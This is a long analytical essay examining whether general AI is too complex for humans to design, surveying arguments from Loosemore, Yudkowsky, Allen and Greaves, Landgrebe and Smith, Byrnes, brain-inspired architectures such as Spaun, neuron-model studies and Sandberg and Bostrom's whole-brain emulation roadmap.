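The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued against the way his colleagues worked in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, a paper for a 2006 workshop on AGI. He used "complex" as complex-systems researchers do. A system is complex if it behaves in regular ways as a whole, but nobody can derive those regularities from the rules its parts follow. He called this gap a global-local disconnect.

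The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a standard example. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, regains its shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The rules contain nothing about movement, and people discovered the glider by running the game.

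Loosemore then argued that intelligence is probably this kind of behaviour. His evidence was that the parts of known complex systems tend to affect one another in tangled, nonlinear ways, and that every proposal for an intelligent machine seemed to include such parts, especially once it covered how the machine would develop. His argument did not depend on the difficulty of any one task, such as planning. He accepted that nobody could prove this step, and thought the disconnect ruled out a proof.

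If Loosemore was right, engineers cannot start from a list of the abilities they want and work back to the mechanisms. He worried that they would not notice this, because a design might do well on narrow problems and its builders might spend years extending it, although no extension would ever reach human intelligence. The designs that do work might depend on a few odd mechanisms that have no meaning at the level of objects and ideas. Nobody could deduce in advance that a mind needed these mechanisms, or explain afterwards why they helped.

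As a remedy, Loosemore proposed that researchers build many systems with different local mechanisms and measure how each performs as a whole. He wanted these systems to stay close to human cognition because it is the one general intelligence that already works. He called this programme "theoretical psychology". It involves modelling how people form concepts, remember and reason, and requires no brain scans or data about synapses. An accurate enough copy of a brain would include the odd mechanisms too, but he did not recommend making one.

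The Game of Life also shows that people can design things by experiment despite the disconnect. Conway chose his rules after a long period of trying alternatives. Enthusiasts later built working computers inside the game by finding useful patterns through experiment and fitting them together. They could not have derived those patterns from the rules, but once they had observed how a pattern behaved, they could use it as a component. Loosemore's own remedy relies on this kind of design. To support the design-limit premise, he would also have to show that the experiments would take too long. He expected the opposite, because the few earlier attempts at something similar had produced impressive results quickly.

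He also thought his argument predicted the repeated false starts of AI's first fifty years, but slow computers and a shortage of data would explain them too. He conceded that researchers who ignored the problem would never find clear evidence of it, which makes the argument hard to test. Training has since produced capable systems that nobody can analyse in detail. Researchers developed them mostly through the kind of trial and measurement he was asking for, but without keeping close to human psychology.

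### Yudkowsky's case for designing something complex

Loosemore had already argued about this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In a 2006 exchange included in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he objected to basing intelligence on Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. He thought people who did so had confused an approximate description of a system with its mechanism, and he compared them to the ancient astronomers who kept adding circles to a mistaken model of the planets. Yudkowsky agreed that real intelligence has subtleties that standard Bayesian theory leaves out.

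Yudkowsky had made a strong case for the complexity of minds a few years earlier, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything, and described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". On his account, a mind needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, arranged in five levels: code (or neurons, in a person), senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He expected an AI to be about as complex as a human mind, though less messy.

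Yudkowsky also thought that people can make a task look far more complex than it is by working at the wrong level. He imagined researchers who want a machine to do arithmetic but don't know that a processor adds by applying a few simple rules to binary digits. They instead store every sum as a separate fact, such as that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. To add any two 32-bit numbers, they would need 2⁶⁴ facts, or about eighteen billion billion. They might conclude that addition was too complex to program, when they had only missed the simple rules at the level below. Von Neumann's ever-growing description of triangles may have the same problem. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that AI researchers were making this mistake.

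Yudkowsky favoured design because designers can do things that evolution cannot. Natural selection preserves a change only if it is useful straight away. In the genetic code, for example, 64 three-letter words of DNA specify only twenty amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning might be useful, but it would damage proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers can plan coordinated changes like this. But he thought natural selection had probably refined the simpler levels of the brain far more than any programming team could.

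He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", because many features of the brain are responses to biological limits. Neurons can fire only about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in under a second has to take fewer than 200 sequential steps. The brain may therefore find a relevant memory by comparing the present situation with all its memories at once. A computer performs billions of steps a second, so its designers might do better with a method that uses many more sequential steps but much less parallel hardware.

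Yudkowsky's most detailed example was vision. The visual cortex devotes far more cells to the centre of the visual field than to the edges. If it saw everything as sharply as it sees the centre, it would need 10,000 times as many cells. But this arrangement means that the same object produces a completely different pattern of activity depending on where it appears, and programmers would have to allow for this in everything they built on top. Yudkowsky recommended starting with cruder senses that programmers could keep track of. An early AI might operate in a virtual world of billiard balls, a Go board or computer code, with a sense designed for that world.

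Yudkowsky thought that imitating human vision without understanding its role in intelligence would help only by accident. In cats, about a million nerve fibres run to the visual cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and about ten million run back. Neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the return fibres. Yudkowsky believed that they help to create mental images, a function that designers relying on the accepted theory could easily leave out. This is a weakness of brain-inspired design that emulation might avoid. His solution was to develop a better theory of what the senses are for.

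He also acknowledged that some barrier might let 750 megabytes of DNA specify a general intelligence but prevent any amount of human design from doing so. That is very close to the design-limit premise. He did not argue against it, and the rest of his case assumes it is false.

As part of that case, Yudkowsky argued that people would not have to design the whole of an advanced mind. They could build a "seed AI", a primitive but complete mind able to understand and improve its own code. He stressed that people would still have to build this first general intelligence themselves. Its help would then raise *d*, the most complexity that people can reach by design, but how far depends on how quickly design gets harder. Suppose a team with an ability of 1 builds a machine with an ability of 2 in some period. If the effort of designing a mind is proportional to its ability, each generation can double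 the ability of the last. If the effort grows with the square of ability, the second machine has an ability of about 2.8, and later ones level off at 4. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky described the functions that a mind would need without specifying how to build them, so his theory is a reason to attempt design more than evidence that it will work. He shows that someone can accept that general intelligence requires great complexity and still reject the premise that people can't design something that complex. Training has since given learned systems abilities that he expected programmers to build one subsystem at a time, which makes the minimum complexity that designers must supply themselves look lower.

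### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, in response to Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without much more capable software, and that creating such software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition.

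Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they tend to need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage that the blog The Dish reprinted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain kept revealing more variation among neurons, which made its structure harder to understand. They thought this would end one day, because a brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. On their argument, the brake would therefore delay the design of a mind without permanently preventing it.

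*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by AI Impacts, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI from Allen and Greaves's article: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. Duplication would run into the "complexity brake", their term for how progress slows as researchers uncover more complexity, because a scan shows how a brain's parts are arranged, but modellers also have to know how those parts behave. They thought the brake also applied to building from scratch, and that AI research was still far from human-level intelligence.

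The complexity brake gives no clear advantage to copying, because Allen and Greaves did not argue that it slows designers more than people making copies. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon rejected their view of duplication in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), replying that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This is essentially the premise behind copying. It answers the objection about understanding the brain as a whole, but Allen and Greaves had also said that modellers need to understand the parts.

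Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. Allen and Greaves had contrasted the brain with a computer's regular arrays of identical transistors, saying that evolution and the environment had individually refined every neural circuit. Kurzweil answered with his argument that the genome is too small to specify so much unique detail, so the brain must repeat a limited number of structures. The copies come to differ through learning, but he pointed out that AI systems learn too.

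Repetition makes the brain simpler to describe, but the brake concerns how hard the brain is to understand, and even a short description can be extremely hard to understand. For instance, the rules of a Turing machine with five states and two symbols fit in a table with ten entries. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such small machines can run before stopping, counting only those that eventually stop. For five states, the maximum is 47,176,870 steps, which nobody proved until 2024. Even if the brain repeats one kind of circuit a billion times, neuroscientists may still need decades to explain that circuit and how its copies work together.

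The complexity brake argument is weakest when applied to building AI from scratch. Neuroscientists have to study the brain as it is, with whatever variation it contains, while engineers can choose designs they find manageable. Allen and Greaves could answer that no manageable design would be intelligent enough, but that reply assumes the threshold and design-limit premises without giving evidence for them. AI Impacts also found too little evidence in the article for its claims about the speed of progress. Judging those claims would require comparable measures of how far brain science and AI had come and how fast each was moving. Without such measures, slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

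### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Allen and Greaves thought AGI would take a long time, but Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that it is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They revised and expanded the book but kept its core argument, which the foreword to the first edition (2022) sets out step by step.

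They define AGI as AI that at least equals human intelligence or copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world. They argue that the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They conclude that AGI is impossible because no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain. They reach the same conclusion about machines with the general abilities of a crow, and compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

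Landgrebe and Smith use "emulation" to mean any imitation of one thing's behaviour by another, which is broader than copying a particular brain. Their argument therefore applies to both brain-inspired design and whole-brain emulation. It implies that *m*, the minimum complexity for general intelligence, is greater than both *d*, the most that people can reach by design, and *c*, the most they can reach by copying. Someone who cites Landgrebe and Smith to show that minds are too complex to design has to explain why the same argument does not rule out copying.

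Landgrebe and Smith's argument rests largely on two properties of complex systems. Such systems are "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over space and time leave out important information about them. They are also "non-Markovian", meaning that what they do next depends on much more than their last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no statistical model can reliably predict such systems, and that even an approximate model would fail because its results would diverge exponentially from reality.

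William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, replied to the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He points out that the claim that nobody can model a complex system may mean either that no known method works or that no method could ever work. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but he finds the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith often refer to "known", "existing" or "available" mathematics, and they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary breakthrough will never come.

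Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith use this result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof about minds. He also notes that the complexity scientists they cite, Stefan Thurner and colleagues, believe people can understand complex systems and describe those systems as algorithmic.

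Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI does not need a perfect model. People manage in a complicated world despite very incomplete knowledge of it. They have car accidents and miss puns, so a machine can do the same and still have human-level intelligence. A model always leaves out some detail, which can be an advantage. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a description of every atom would only be distracting. He adds that engineers can build steam engines and computers without a complete mathematical analysis of them.

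The point about exponential error deserves a more specific answer than Rapaport gives. He takes it as a claim about how long the calculation would take, but it is better understood as a claim about precision. In many complex systems, a small initial error *ε* grows to roughly *ε*e^(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* measures how fast similar states move apart. To keep the error below *δ* until time *T*, the initial measurement has to satisfy

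*ε* < *δ*e^(−*λT*).

The precision needed for a forecast increases exponentially with the length of time it covers. If brains behave like this, nobody will predict a person's exact thoughts far ahead.

Neither a generally intelligent machine nor a useful brain emulation has to predict exactly what a particular brain would do. A weather simulation stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks, but the weather it produces is still realistic. Similarly, an emulation could make different choices from the original person and still reason as well, with the same memories and character. Even the original brain would probably not repeat itself exactly if it could start twice from almost the same state. A model's errors matter if they damage its ability to think rather than only change which thoughts it has, and exponential growth in error does not show which will happen.

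Landgrebe and Smith could reply that modellers would still have to represent the parts correctly, and that the parts of an organism are complex systems too. They believe that explaining how the brain produces the mind would require understanding every cell, and every component of a cell, that contributes to consciousness. This is a serious difficulty for emulation if the fine details matter, but a much weaker objection to a machine that works differently from the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject such alternatives, but Rapaport compares their position to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

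Landgrebe and Smith treat the mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so conversation is a useful test of their argument. In the first edition, they held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Chatbots now hold long, coherent conversations on almost any subject, though their makers have no equations that predict what they will say. Chatbots still make mistakes, but their success is strong evidence against the inference that if nobody can model an ability mathematically, nobody can build a machine that has it. Rapaport himself underestimated these systems when he wrote in 2024 that they only seemed to reason.

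His argument that an imperfect model may be enough does not show how imperfect it can be. Engineers designing a machine can find out by testing what it can do. People emulating a brain also have to find out which of its details a copy must get right.

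## What brain-inspired design copies and what it leaves out

Designers who borrow from the brain also have to decide which of its details matter, but they can leave out far more than people who emulate a whole brain. They keep the features they think produce intelligence and supply the rest through ordinary engineering and training. They risk leaving out something general intelligence needs.

### The whole-brain architecture method

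Yamakawa sets out a detailed procedure for choosing what to keep. He works with the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which has promoted the approach since 2015. The approach starts from the hypothesis that the brain combines many learning devices with well-defined functions. If so, engineers could reach AGI by imitating each device and connecting the imitations in the same pattern.

Yamakawa sets the method's level of detail at what he calls a uniform circuit, a population of nearly identical neurons in one part of the brain. He considers whole regions such as the hippocampus or cerebellum too coarse to explain behaviour, while including the chemistry inside neurons would make the design complicated and computationally demanding. Receiving neurons can distinguish the types of neuron that contact them, so the output of a uniform circuit can work like a single variable passed from one part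 of a program to another.

Researchers first draw a map of these circuits from published anatomy. The map lists each circuit's cell count, its chemical messenger and whether it excites or inhibits its targets, and arrows show the bundles of nerve fibres between circuits. Data for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, come mainly from humans, but data for other regions often come from monkeys and rodents, so the map is a composite of several mammals.

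The next job is to work out what each circuit does. Neuroscientists usually look for neural activity that tracks something in the outside world, such as an animal's location. This works for some cells, but activity in most of the brain mixes many kinds of information. Yamakawa's alternative starts from the anatomy, which is known in outline almost everywhere, and has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a region, decide what it does as a whole, and check that some arrangement of software components could do the same job.
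2. They divide that job into smaller functions in as many ways as they can, matching the functions to circuits and the signals between them to real connections.
3. They reject the divisions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

When several hypotheses about a region survive, Yamakawa keeps them all, even if they contradict one another, to avoid ruling out good designs too early. Researchers first used the method to identify which part of the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, tracks an animal's position from its own movements.

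Programmers then build software from one of these hypotheses. Because systems made of several learning components are hard to control, the programmers begin with simple rule-following substitutes for all the components and replace them one at a time with modules that learn. They test the result by measuring its overall performance and by comparing its structure, the behaviour of its components and the timing of their activity with those of the brain. They could also disable a component and compare the effects with those of a brain injury.

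Separate teams would build programs for different tasks, but the shared map would show which of their components correspond to the same circuit. Engineers could then keep the more faithful version or combine the two, though in 2021 this merging was still only planned. Generality depends heavily on it, because an AGI has to apply what it learns from one task to others.

The map itself would not be very complex. A map of 1,000 circuits would have about a million possible connections. Recording which of them exist would take about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and adding a two-byte estimate of each connection's size would bring the total to around two megabytes, far less than Kurzweil's estimate of 25 megabytes for the design of the brain. People can handle a two-megabyte specification, and most of the finished system's complexity would come from training.

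The components are more likely to cause difficulty, because anatomy narrows down what a circuit might do but does not determine it. Yamakawa acknowledges that analysing a natural organ as if someone had engineered it may not work, although he expects evolution to have given many of its mechanisms a purpose. He also accepts that something may still be missing even when every component works. This method would tend to miss Loosemore's odd mechanisms, which affect the whole system but have no meaning of their own.

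Other designs copy much less of the brain. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning the functions of cortical areas to existing software and connecting the modules according to which areas work together in people. An image-recognition program would replace the primary visual cortex, and a large language model would take over the functions of the frontmost part of the brain. Nearly all of such a system's complexity would come from training the modules rather than from the brain.

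### Spaun

Spaun, a brain-like network described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012), shows what designers can achieve by building in functions themselves. It has about 2.5 million model neurons that communicate with brief pulses, as real neurons do. The Blue Brain Project had already simulated about a million neurons in much greater biological detail, but Eliasmith and colleagues wanted to connect neural activity to behaviour.

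Spaun's only input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images, and it answers by drawing with a simulated arm. An "A" followed by a number indicates which of eight tasks to do. It can copy a handwritten digit in the same style, recognise a digit, or learn which of three choices currently brings the most reward. It can also repeat a list, count, and answer questions about the contents of a list. In the last two tasks, it works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new case.

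The designers gave each part of the network a function consistent with what neuroscientists believed about the corresponding region. The part representing the visual cortex compresses an image into a pattern of activity that stands for a concept, such as the number two. A model of the basal ganglia directs the flow of information between the other parts, so the same circuits can serve different tasks. To store a list, Spaun combines each item with its position and adds the results:

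memory = (first item ⊗ position 1) + (second item ⊗ position 2) + …

Here ⊗ is an operation that compresses two patterns into one of the same kind. To recall an item, the network partly reverses the operation for the relevant position. The designers specified such calculations and used an optimisation program to find connection strengths that make the neurons perform them. They could have trained the connections instead, but that was slower.

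Spaun recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98 percent for people. Its adjusted score on the harder rule-finding task was 88 percent, while people average 89 percent on intelligence-test puzzles that use the same kind of rule. When repeating lists, it recalled the first and last items most accurately, as people do. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the model's predicted range.

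But Spaun could not learn a completely new task. Its concepts were mostly limited to the digits zero to nine, it could not move its eye or shift its attention, and it lacked many brain areas. Only the reward task changed the strengths of its connections. Eliasmith and colleagues expected that the same methods and more computing power would overcome many of these limits. In a later talk, *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith described a version with 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections that could adapt to changes in how its arm moved.

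Spaun is good evidence that people can design the coordination between many brain-like parts, but much weaker evidence that they can design a general intelligence this way. Its designers knew the eight tasks in advance. They could extend Spaun to some new tasks by reusing its circuits, but a general intelligence has to make such extensions for itself.

### Byrnes's case for brain-inspired AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that designers can succeed without understanding most of what neuroscientists are trying to explain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he accepts that parts of the brain may be impossible to understand in practice.

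Byrnes's main example is a circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996, using a program that tried random variations on a reconfigurable chip and kept those that worked best. The final circuit used just 37 logic gates for a job that seemed to need many more. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, not all its transistors acted as on-off switches, and some of its parts appeared to affect each other through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Byrnes expects evolution to have exploited the side effects of neurons in the same way. He also quotes a history of neuroscience on a cluster of about thirty nerve cells in lobsters and crabs. Scientists have long known how these cells connect, but they still cannot fully explain how the cluster works.

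Yet the cluster simply produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes generalises from this case. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and why it helps, then write a program that does the same. An animal survives by exploiting regularities in its surroundings, so those regularities should explain the useful part of a circuit's behaviour, however strange the circuit may be inside.

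Byrnes's claim is nearly the opposite of von Neumann's conjecture that a full description of what the brain does would be longer than a description of its wiring. Both can be true, because Byrnes only needs to describe the useful part. A designer might not have to list everything that people recognise as a triangle if a fairly short learning procedure could produce the same skill from examples.

Byrnes's claim therefore depends on separating the brain's learning algorithm from the content it learns and from innate behaviour. When a reader asked whether designers could study psychology instead of brains, he answered that designers chiefly want the algorithm, while experiments on adults mostly reveal learned content and experiments on infants mostly reveal instincts. He thinks the neocortex runs a fairly uniform algorithm that learns to predict what will happen and chooses actions that bring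 reward. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates most instincts. An instinct might have no tidy explanation if, for example, it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499.

In 2025 Byrnes took this further and argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers have yet to discover, citing the human cortex as proof that one exists. If he is right, the minimum design complexity for AGI is low, and the design-limit premise loses much of its appeal. But a simple algorithm may still take a long time to find. The lobster's rhythm is an easy case because everyone already knew what the circuit was for, and nobody yet knows that about most circuits in the neocortex. Byrnes described his own view that AGI might be only a few decades away as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

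He also cited the five-state Turing machines, whose longest run was still unknown when he wrote, as a case where simple rules produced behaviour that nobody could explain. A 2024 proof established the longest run, which shows that a problem can seem impenetrable for decades and still be solved, although proving what a machine does is not always the same as explaining it.

### Objections from Byrnes's readers

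One reader argued that the neocortex's algorithm would work poorly in a brain a hundred times smaller, because it needs trillions of synapses. Byrnes disagreed, because he thinks small patches of cortex do similar calculations in rats and people, and that birds and lizards have equivalent groups of cells. But he accepted that human intelligence requires a great many of these patches. The threshold would then be a minimum number of parts, which designers can reach by repeating a component and buying more hardware.

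He conceded in his reply that the patches also need suitable starting connections between regions, and signals from older parts of the brain that direct the learning, for example by marking human speech as worth attention. These are part of the starting design, and some come from the structures that Byrnes finds hardest to understand. He believes that AGI does not need the full set of human social instincts, although understanding them would help make it safe. Someone who thinks that intelligence needs more of this innate guidance will estimate a higher minimum design complexity, and nobody has measured how much guidance is enough.

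The same reader doubted that people are truly general learners. Byrnes replied that human learning does rely on assumptions, such as that a sequence of events will tend to repeat, and would fail in a universe where each repetition made the next less likely. He considers such cases too unusual to matter much, and since AGI only has to match people, any limits on human generality make the target easier to reach.

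Another criticism concerned Byrnes's claim that human intelligence would be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. A reader pointed out that he was using two standards, since he wanted to explain only a list of abilities in humans but everything that helps the worm survive. Byrnes agreed that the human brain is far harder to understand by any single standard, and added a paragraph saying so. This doesn't undermine his argument, because an engineer needs to reproduce only a particular set of abilities.

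One reader also thought that machines would eventually need chips with pulsing artificial neurons to compete with the brain's low energy use. Byrnes calculated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as a worker on the minimum wage. A brain runs on 20 watts, so the computer could use 200 kilowatts. High energy use might slow the spread of AGI, but it is a weak reason to think that designers cannot build it.

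Robin Hanson's related argument, also mentioned in the discussion, is that an artificial ear restores useful hearing without simulating the tissue it replaces. It only has to turn incoming sound into the right outgoing signals. This supports brain-inspired design, but also emulation, because it suggests that a copy could leave out much of the biology. Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to preserve someone's personality.

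### How much detail a model neuron needs

Most artificial networks use very simple neurons, and some researchers think they are too simple. A team from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University, Peking University and elsewhere argued this in Nature Computational Science in August 2024. According to the Live Science article *Novel Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI*, the team contrasted the usual approach of making networks larger, which they called external complexity, with making each neuron more complex, which they called internal complexity.

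Their richer neuron was the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow through a cell's membrane. Its central equation is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *I*(sodium) − *I*(potassium) − *I*(leak),

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the incoming current. The other three terms are currents through the membrane. Further equations describe how the sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes, which is what produces the neuron's pulse.

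*Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2024), an announcement by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that a small network of these neurons could perform as well as a much larger network of conventional ones. It presents this as an approach to general intelligence. But matching a larger network on a given task shows that the small network is more efficient, not that it has an ability the large one lacks, let alone a general one.

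*BrainFuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how far the finding extends. It compares Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with a standard simple model, in which a neuron adds up its input, gradually leaks it away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Both were trained under the same conditions on images, speech and other sequences. The detailed neurons did as well or better, especially when noise was added to the input, and training took only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. However, the versions that scored highest on clean data lost more accuracy when the data was noisy, so some of the robustness came with lower accuracy on clean data.

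Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, looked for the best balance between the number of neurons and their complexity. They gave each network a fixed budget of trainable numbers, which they divided as

*P* = *N*(*k*ₑ + *k*𝒸),

where *P* is the budget, *N* is the number of neurons, *k*ₑ is the part of each neuron's share that goes to its internal workings, and *k*𝒸 is the part that goes to its connections. Their neurons have internal memory units that fade at different speeds, so the researchers could make each neuron more or less complex by changing the number of units.

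Spieler and colleagues tested these networks on adding pairs of spoken digits and on predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia. On both tasks, neurons of intermediate complexity did best for a given budget. When the budget on the text task was quadrupled, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The researchers explain these results by two kinds of diminishing returns. Making a neuron more complex reduces the errors in its output only down to a limit, and adding neurons eventually produces signals that largely repeat one another.

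These results are a good reason to question very simple neuron models, but they do not favour the greatest possible biological detail. They also do little to support the design-limit premise, because the same few equations describe every Hodgkin-Huxley neuron in a network and so add very little to the length of a design. Designers can also copy richer neurons if those prove necessary.

### Where the NeuroAI programme stands

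Researchers now call the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI "NeuroAI". In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss it. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, turned the results into a roadmap, which they updated in October 2026.

Some researchers trace several advances in AI to particular discoveries about the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for instance, found that the visual cortex processes images in stages. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used this idea in convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image. A principle like this takes up very little of a design, and it helps engineers mainly by directing their search towards something that works.

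Zador and colleagues see three gaps in current AI that they think larger models alone are unlikely to close, and suggest what the brain might contribute to each:

- **Physical action.** AI copes poorly with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Animals have bodies and brains that evolved together, and they learn by predicting the results of their own movements.
- **Continual learning.** Most AI systems stop learning when training ends. In the brain, the hippocampus quickly records individual events and the neocortex slowly extracts what they have in common. Chemical signals such as dopamine help to control when learning happens and how much.
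- **Efficiency.** Training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Brains save energy partly by keeping most of their neurons quiet at any moment.

Fifty gigawatt-hours would power a 20-watt brain for about 285,000 years. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child's brain begins with wiring rules that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine. It is also a forecast that scaling will not close these gaps. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may keep bringing improvements, and they report that learned skills already let robots walk over natural terrain and drones race at champion level.

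In the next five years, they want researchers to build AI with several memory systems that learn at different speeds. Over the following five, they hope to start training from structured connections instead of the usual random ones, with computers finding these structures by searching through compact sets of rules. Their ten-to-twenty-year goal is a system that organises itself from something like a genome and has useful knowledge before training. This is a plan to find the kind of short design that the genome suggests is possible, and it relies on automated search as much as on human insight.

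Brain-inspired design still has too few people who can both analyse a brain and build a machine, so engineers often borrow loose metaphors while more useful discoveries go unused for years. University researchers have trouble getting experimental chips made, laboratories use incompatible models and data formats, and nobody has coordinated the separate lines of work. No one has yet shown that combining these principles would produce general intelligence.

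The roadmap also includes copying. Zador and colleagues propose computer models that combine a connectome with a simulated body, starting with a simplified mouse brain within five years and reaching a human brain in about twenty. They warn that a connectome does not produce behaviour by itself, but they expect the human model to reveal design principles that nobody can currently work out from theory. On this plan, better copies would also help people design new systems, so progress in mapping brains would not necessarily put emulation ahead of brain-inspired design.

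## Whether copying a brain avoids the need to understand it

Emulation has an advantage over brain-inspired design only if copying a brain takes much less understanding than designing a mind. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), makes the fullest case that it does. They distinguish knowing how brain tissue is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's small parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and that if both are accurate enough, the emulation will behave intelligently even if its builders cannot explain how.

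Sandberg and Bostrom accept that copying a brain requires some understanding of it. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and they need to know something about what the brain does as a whole to test the model. This is consistent with the copying premise, which is only that nobody has to understand the whole brain. The premise leaves open how much people must know about the parts, and most of the disagreement is about that.

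### From a preserved brain to a running model

The roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means imaging a preserved brain slice by slice, as researchers do to map a connectome. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop participants settled on a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third.

Translation turns the images into software. Programs first correct distortions and fill in lost data, then trace the cells, find the synapses and identify each cell's type. They must also estimate values that the images do not directly show, such as the strength of a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this estimation the hardest and least understood problem in image interpretation. Finally, researchers attach a mathematical model to each kind of part.

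During simulation, a computer updates the state of every part of the model in steps of a millisecond or less. The model also needs a body, either simulated or robotic, to turn its outgoing signals into movement and send sensations back. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, and an emulated person might too.

The body is a fairly small problem by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model needs. The spinal cord is a harder problem because it stores some of what a person has learned about controlling movement. An emulation attached to someone else's spinal cord might be practically paralysed for months while it adapted. Scanning the original cord would avoid this and add little work,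 since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

### How much detail to copy

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of software modules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. Several levels in between divide each neuron into compartments, short sections that each have a single voltage. The estimates below are for one human brain running in real time.

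| Level | What the model keeps track of | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each compartment | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |
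| 10. Single molecules | The type, position and velocity of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The electrophysiology figure is 10¹⁵ compartments multiplied by 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps a second. The same method gives 10¹⁹ for the spiking network (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second), so the first row may be ten times too low. With either figure, moving from level 4 to level 5 adds only a quarter to the storage but multiplies the computing by at least a thousand.

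The largest supercomputers now perform somewhat more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is nearly fast enough to simulate a spiking network but thousands of times too slow to simulate electrophysiology in real time. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the state and location of protein complexes.

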